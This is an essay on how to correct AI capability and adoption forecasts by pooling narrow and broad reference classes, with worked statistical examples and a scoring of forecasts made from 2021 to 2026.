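The long record is weak evidence about when AI will first be able to do something, because forecasts about computing did well and the timing studies don't clearly show whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Even Brooks's account of technology gives little reason to expect slow progress in capabilities now. He counts about sixty years of research behind today's language models, and says that once a technology works well in the laboratory, a "gold rush" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. If AI is in that phase, the decades of research that made up its longest delay are over.

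The long record is much more useful for forecasting adoption, because people and institutions caused most of the delays in it, and they will still be there when AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately, and uses the long record for adoption, the part it covers. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, based mainly on recent trends in AI itself. He then estimates how long AI will take after that to do half of those jobs. He starts from the 20 years that the personal computer took and shortens them, because AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way and could help companies install it. He gives a 50% chance that this second wait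 will be under ten years. The halving is a guess, as he more or less admits when he says he chose a number that experts wouldn't object to too strongly.

Not every kind of adoption is slow, as AI revenue shows, and social effects can surprise people in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by September 2025, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. Moving every social forecast later would have improved forecasts about elections but worsened those about companions, while giving a wider range of dates would have improved both.

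The delays in the long record can also change. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines. AI may help discover them quickly, but they still have to go through years of clinical trials. For Kapoor and colleagues, this is a reason to ask whether trials could be faster, and they have founded a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. If trials do become faster, forecasters who rely on how long past medicines took will predict dates that are too late.

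## How does the choice change a forecast, and can the two classes be combined?

Suppose someone forecasts in 2026 that AI will gain some capability in ten years. Suppose also that the average timing ratio is 0.5 for forecasts about AI since 2012 (the narrow class) and 1.5 for forecasts about technology in general (the broad class). All numbers in this example are illustrative. Correcting by the narrow class moves the date from 2036 to 2031 (10 × 0.5 = 5 years), and correcting by the broad class moves it to 2041 (10 × 1.5 = 15 years).

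A forecaster who trusts both classes equally can average the logarithms of their ratios, 0.5 and 1.5. The result corresponds to a ratio of about 0.87, which changes a ten-year forecast to 8.7 years. A plain average of the ratios is 1 and leaves the forecast unchanged, but plain averages give more weight to late errors than to early ones. An event that takes half the expected time and one that takes twice as long are equal and opposite errors, yet their ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25. Their logarithms, about −0.69 and 0.69, average zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

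### Weighing one class against the other

Trusting the two classes equally is rarely justified, since the narrow class may contain very few independent results. *Partial pooling* sets the weights by estimating a group's average from both its own data and the average of a larger family of groups. *Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of Gelman and Hill's statistics textbook, explains the method with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but from only two measurements. Its radon level may well be high, but this is weak evidence that it is the highest. Partial pooling moves every county's average toward the state's, especially where there are few measurements. AI since 2012 could be a similar case, with an extreme average based on few independent results.

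For the ten-year forecast, we want the average log error of AI forecasts, and we have two estimates of it. The average of n past AI errors is uncertain because n is small. If single errors within one technology have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their average is σ²/n. The broad average is uncertain for another reason, which is that AI may differ from other technologies. If the average errors of different technologies have a standard deviation of τ, the variance is τ². The best combination weights each estimate by one over its variance, so the weight on the narrow class is

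w = (n/σ²) ÷ (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

corrected mean = w × narrow mean + (1 − w) × broad mean

In lecture notes on Bayesian statistics, Breheny calls the other weight, 1 − w, the shrinkage factor. It is 1 when the group's own data get no weight and 0 when they get all of it.

Let τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8. With four independent AI errors:

w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.64/4) ≈ 0.61

corrected mean = 0.61 × (−0.69) + 0.39 × 0.41 ≈ −0.26

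The corrected ratio is e^(−0.26) ≈ 0.77, so the forecast becomes 7.7 years. With only one independent error, w falls to 0.28 and the forecast becomes 11.0 years. Here are the results for other numbers of errors, along with what happens if the broad class has no bias (a ratio of 1):

| Independent AI errors (n) | Weight on the narrow class | Forecast if the broad ratio is 1.5 | Forecast if the broad ratio is 1 |
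|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 11.0 years | 8.2 years |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 10.0 years | 7.7 years |
| 4 | 0.61 | 7.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 0.80 | 6.3 years | 5.8 years |

With a broad ratio of 1.5, the correction changes direction at about n = 1.5. Two people who accept the same records and formula can therefore move the date in opposite directions, earlier if they think AI has surprised forecasters several times and later if they think it has really done so only once.

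Dividing σ² by τ² gives 2.56, so the broad class carries as much information as about two and a half independent errors from AI forecasts. In the radon data, the state average carried as much information as about five readings from a county.

That figure depends heavily on τ, which is a guess here. The chapter's 85 counties were enough to estimate how much counties differ, but few studies of old forecasts report an average timing error for each technology. If τ were 0.2, the broad class would carry as much weight as 16 AI errors, and even four independent surprises would leave the forecast at 12.0 years. If τ were 1, the same four surprises would reduce it to 5.8 years.

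Solar power is weak evidence that technologies usually differ a lot, since it is one extreme case and people study its costs partly because they fell so dramatically. With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, a ratio as low as solar's 0.16 should occur in only about one technology in a hundred, even if we count all the solar projections as a single observation. A larger τ would make that ratio less surprising and would put more weight on the narrow class.

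Even with a good estimate of the average error, a single forecast is very uncertain. If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the 80% range is roughly 2.6 to 23 years for the forecast of 7.7 years, and 3.5 to 35 years for the forecast of 11.0 years. The chance that the capability arrives within the original ten years is 62% with four independent surprises and 46% with one. That difference matters to someone making plans, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the gap between 2031 and 2041.

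### Counting independent surprises

The n in the formula is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand. Survey researchers have to work it out when they sample many people from a few places, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* gives the usual correction. If m is the number of observations in each cluster and r is the correlation between observations in the same cluster, then

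effective sample size = number of observations ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0, every observation counts in full. If r is 1, each cluster counts as one observation, because the first observation determines all the others.

Suppose someone has collected 30 AI forecasts that missed: ten because of the language models of 2022, ten because of the reasoning models of late 2024 and ten because of the coding agents of late 2025. Suppose also that r is 0.9. With three separate clusters, the effective sample size is

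30 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.3

and the ten-year forecast becomes 8.1 years. But a sceptic could say that all three advances came from training ever larger language models, which makes the 30 forecasts one cluster:

30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

The forecast is now 10.8 years. Collecting more failed forecasts about the same advances would not settle the argument, because even 3,000 forecasts in three clusters have an effective sample size of only 3.3. Results from new periods would help, including periods when AI progressed about as fast as forecasters expected.

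### If technology forecasts have no average bias

The broad ratio of 1.5 is the least certain number in the example. Fye and colleagues found early and late errors equally common, which suggests a ratio closer to 1. If the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, so the broad class only shrinks the correction from the narrow class. The forecast then always moves earlier, to 8.2 years with one independent surprise and 6.6 years with four.

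This would end the dispute over direction if every predicted event eventually happened, but a forecaster also has to allow for the chance that a capability never arrives. Adding a 10% chance of "never" to the forecast of 6.6 years raises the median to 7.4 years, because the 50% probability that defines the median must all come from the remaining 90%. A chance of about 27% returns the median to the original ten years, and a higher chance makes it later than that.

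Mullins could not date 44% of the forecasts in his sample. That figure is too high an estimate of the chance that a predicted AI development never happens, but it shows that this chance could matter as much as the average timing error.

### Computing as a class of middle breadth

Before pooling the two classes, a forecaster should make them as comparable as possible. In *Multilevel linear models*, radon readings on the first floor were about half as high as those in basements, so a county could look safe just because more of its readings came from first floors. The chapter adjusts for the floor before it pools the counties. A forecaster should likewise adjust for whether a forecast is about capability or adoption, because the long record contains more adoption forecasts than the deep-learning record does.

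Another way to make the classes more alike is to replace technology as a whole with computing, where old forecasts did comparatively well.

Suppose computing forecasts have an average ratio of 1, and AI differs less from the rest of computing than technologies differ from one another, so that τ is 0.3. Four independent AI surprises then give a forecast of 7.8 years, and one gives 9.2. With technology as the broad class and a ratio of 1.5, four gave 7.7 years and one gave 11.0. The number of independent surprises therefore matters much less when computing is the broad class.

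The ratio of 1 for computing is a rough guess. Albright's scoring could not detect early arrivals, so the true average could be well below 1. But Herbert Simon's predictions about chess and human-level machines were also computing forecasts, and including them would raise the average.

Splitting the record into computing and other technologies may also be the wrong division. Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and they could not explain from their data why forecasts about computing did better. If method and horizon are what matter, someone who extends a benchmark trend by one year should look at other one-year trend extensions, whatever the technology, and someone guessing about AI in 2050 should look at other long-range guesses.

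### How much old data to keep

Partial pooling treats AI as one technology among many. A forecaster could instead treat all AI forecasts since the 1950s as one series in which something changed around 2012. Economists call such a change a *structural break*. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break can produce better forecasts than discarding all of it, which is the usual advice. The older data bias the estimate because they predate the change, but the added observations also make it less variable. In the paper's analysis, older data help more when the break is small, when outcomes have become more erratic since the break, and when there are few observations after it.

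In the simplest case, the forecaster only wants to know the current average error. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

(share of old data × size of the break)² + σ² ÷ total number of observations

Suppose the average log error shifted from 0.41 to −0.69 at the break, a change of 1.10, and σ is again 0.8. With four independent observations since the break and no old data, the expected squared error is 0.16. Adding one old observation raises it to 0.18, so the forecaster should discard the old data. With only one recent observation, adding one old observation lowers the expected squared error from 0.64 to 0.62, but adding two instead raises it to 0.75. Old AI forecasts are therefore not much use after a threefold change in the timing ratio, even when recent ones are scarce.

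In practice nobody knows the size or the date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods, running 5,000 simulations for each set-up. When the break was large, a statistical test could date it well, and using only later data worked. When the break was small, averaging forecasts from windows of several lengths, without dating the break, often worked better. The method that calculated the best trade-off between bias and variance usually did slightly worse than simply dropping the old data, because it relied on poor estimates of the break. The partial-pooling formula could also do worse than dropping the old data if τ is badly guessed.

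Averaging over windows suits AI because people can reasonably date the break to 2012, to the first large language models or to the faster progress since 2024. A forecaster could calculate the average error since each of these dates and take the mean of the three. The most recent errors are in all three windows, so they would count most.

Pesaran and Timmermann also assume that no new break happens in the period they are forecasting. That is a strong assumption for AI, because forecasters' errors may change again if AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially, and neither record contains a case like that.

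### Weighting cases by similarity

Partial pooling gives flying cars and microchips the same weight within the broad class. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, test a method that lets each past case count according to how closely it resembles the new one:

estimate = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarities

*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a test of similarity-weighted forecasting on film revenues. Ordinary filmgoers read short summaries of 19 new films, covering the plot, the stars and other features, and rated how similar each was to earlier releases. The researchers then forecast each film's revenue by averaging the earlier films' revenues, weighted by similarity. These forecasts were on average twice as accurate as ones based on expert opinion and standard regression, and they were particularly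 good at identifying films that would earn little.

Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investors, and found that a class of comparable cases worked better than a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which investors expected a return of about 50% on a current investment. When they filled in a table of similar investments, they found that their estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The investment was still running, so the exercise couldn't prove their estimate wrong. The same article describes a film-studio head who usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and had never used more than two.

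Applied to AI, the method depends heavily on who does the rating. Take three cases with known or provisional timing ratios: the 2021 forecast of MATH scores (0.2), the scenario *AI 2027* (about 1.4) and self-driving cars (about 3 so far). Someone who rates their similarity to the new forecast at 8, 6 and 2 out of 10 will change ten years to 5.8:

(8 × ln 0.2 + 6 × ln 1.4 + 2 × ln 3) ÷ 16 ≈ −0.54

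e^(−0.54) ≈ 0.58

Someone who rates them 3, 6 and 7 will change it to 13.6. Courtney and colleagues warn that people naturally fixate on the analogy that favours what they already want to do. The test would be fairer if raters read descriptions of the old forecasts without knowing how they turned out. Such raters would be hard to find for forecasts about MATH scores or self-driving cars, but easier to find for obscure ones.

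Similarity weighting also doesn't correct for related cases. If someone enters ten forecasts that all missed because of the same language model, and rates each 9 for similarity, those ten will outweigh all the other cases. Entering their average as a single case would prevent this.

### A test on forecasts from 2021 to 2025

Forecasts made from 2021 to 2025 offer a rough check on which correction would have helped. On a log scale, halving the forecast wait reduces the error only if the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait was below √0.5, or about 0.71. Lengthening the forecast wait by half helps only if the ratio was above √1.5, or about 1.22. Between those values, the original forecast was more accurate than either correction.

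This check covers few cases, many of them related, and so far distant forecasts can only have failed by being too late. The halving was also chosen with hindsight.

Moving the dates earlier would have improved the 2021 and 2022 crowd forecasts for most test scores. The 50% MATH score arrived in about a fifth of the time Hypermind forecast, so halving the wait would have improved that forecast but left it far too cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says forecasters underestimated progress again in the 2023 round, but Hypermind's MATH forecast for that year was about right, and halving the wait would have made it worse.

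By the end of 2024 the best correction for crowds was no longer clear. Epoch AI gives the scores at the time of AI Digest's survey as well as the results, which makes it possible to estimate when AI passed each forecast. On Cybench, the cybersecurity test, the best score was 35%, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. If the odds of a correct answer grew steadily during 2025, the timing ratio was

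ln(1.63 ÷ 0.54) ÷ ln(4.56 ÷ 0.54) ≈ 0.52

By the same method, the ratio was 0.73 for OSWorld, about 1 for FrontierMath and about 2.1 for SWE-bench Verified, counting from the scores after OpenAI announced o3. For RE-Bench it was about 0.9, assuming the score itself grew steadily. Halving the wait would have improved one of the five forecasts and lengthening it would have improved another, but neither change would have improved the other three. For AI revenue the ratio was about 0.6, so forecasting an earlier date would have been better.

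Moving dates earlier would have improved researchers' forecasts the most. If every wait in the 2022 survey were halved, the forecasts would still have implied only about two new milestones in the following three months, but ChatGPT alone met five. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. AI apparently solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If that solution holds up, even half the predicted wait would have been more than 12 years too long.

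Some forecasting errors are too extreme for partial pooling to handle. In 2023, researchers predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python code in 2025, but a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that it could probably do so already. If so, the timing ratio is zero, which has no logarithm. Partial pooling would have to leave out such a forecast, as it leaves out events that never happen.

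The experts on the LEAP panel, who forecast from 2025, would also have been more accurate with earlier dates for most test scores and at least one measure of AI use. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd estimates that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. A forecast of nine months instead of six would have been closer whenever the real wait was longer than about seven months, so moving their dates later would usually have helped.

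Individual cases are harder to score. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months as false "in the relevant sense", but commenters disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or economically useful code. A 2023 forecast by Amodei, quoted in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, was about right if judged generously. He said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation.

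Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. Todd counts him among the few who foresaw what happened by the autumn of 2026. If we date the achievement to September, the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 1.2, and lengthening the forecast by half would have made it slightly less accurate.

Enthusiasts also got mathematics wrong, in the opposite direction to the researchers. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, his forecast was about nine months too early, while the surveyed researchers' forecast was almost three decades too late. A rule that shifted all AI forecasts in the same direction would have made one of these worse.

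The leaders' boldest predictions are still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a sceptical assessment of Anthropic's forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. More generally, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that there are no settled cases against which to check forecasters' accuracy on human-level AI.

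**Scenario writers.** The best correction for *AI 2027* depends on which estimate of its accuracy one accepts. Lengthening its predicted waits by half would have helped if real progress ran at less than about 82% of the scenario's pace, and the estimates of 65% and 75% are both below that. Todd, citing the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, puts the pace at 70% to 90%, and at the upper end of that range the scenario was more accurate without correction. On AI's contribution to the speed of research, reality was about five months ahead of the scenario by November 2026. That gives a ratio of roughly 0.8, which is also too close to 1 for either correction to help.

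Lifland and Kokotajlo have tried this kind of correction on their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, they calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company could probably replace its entire human research staff with AI at some point in 2027. This newer forecast may also be wrong, but the February correction was based on ten months of results from a single scenario, so its effective sample size was close to one.
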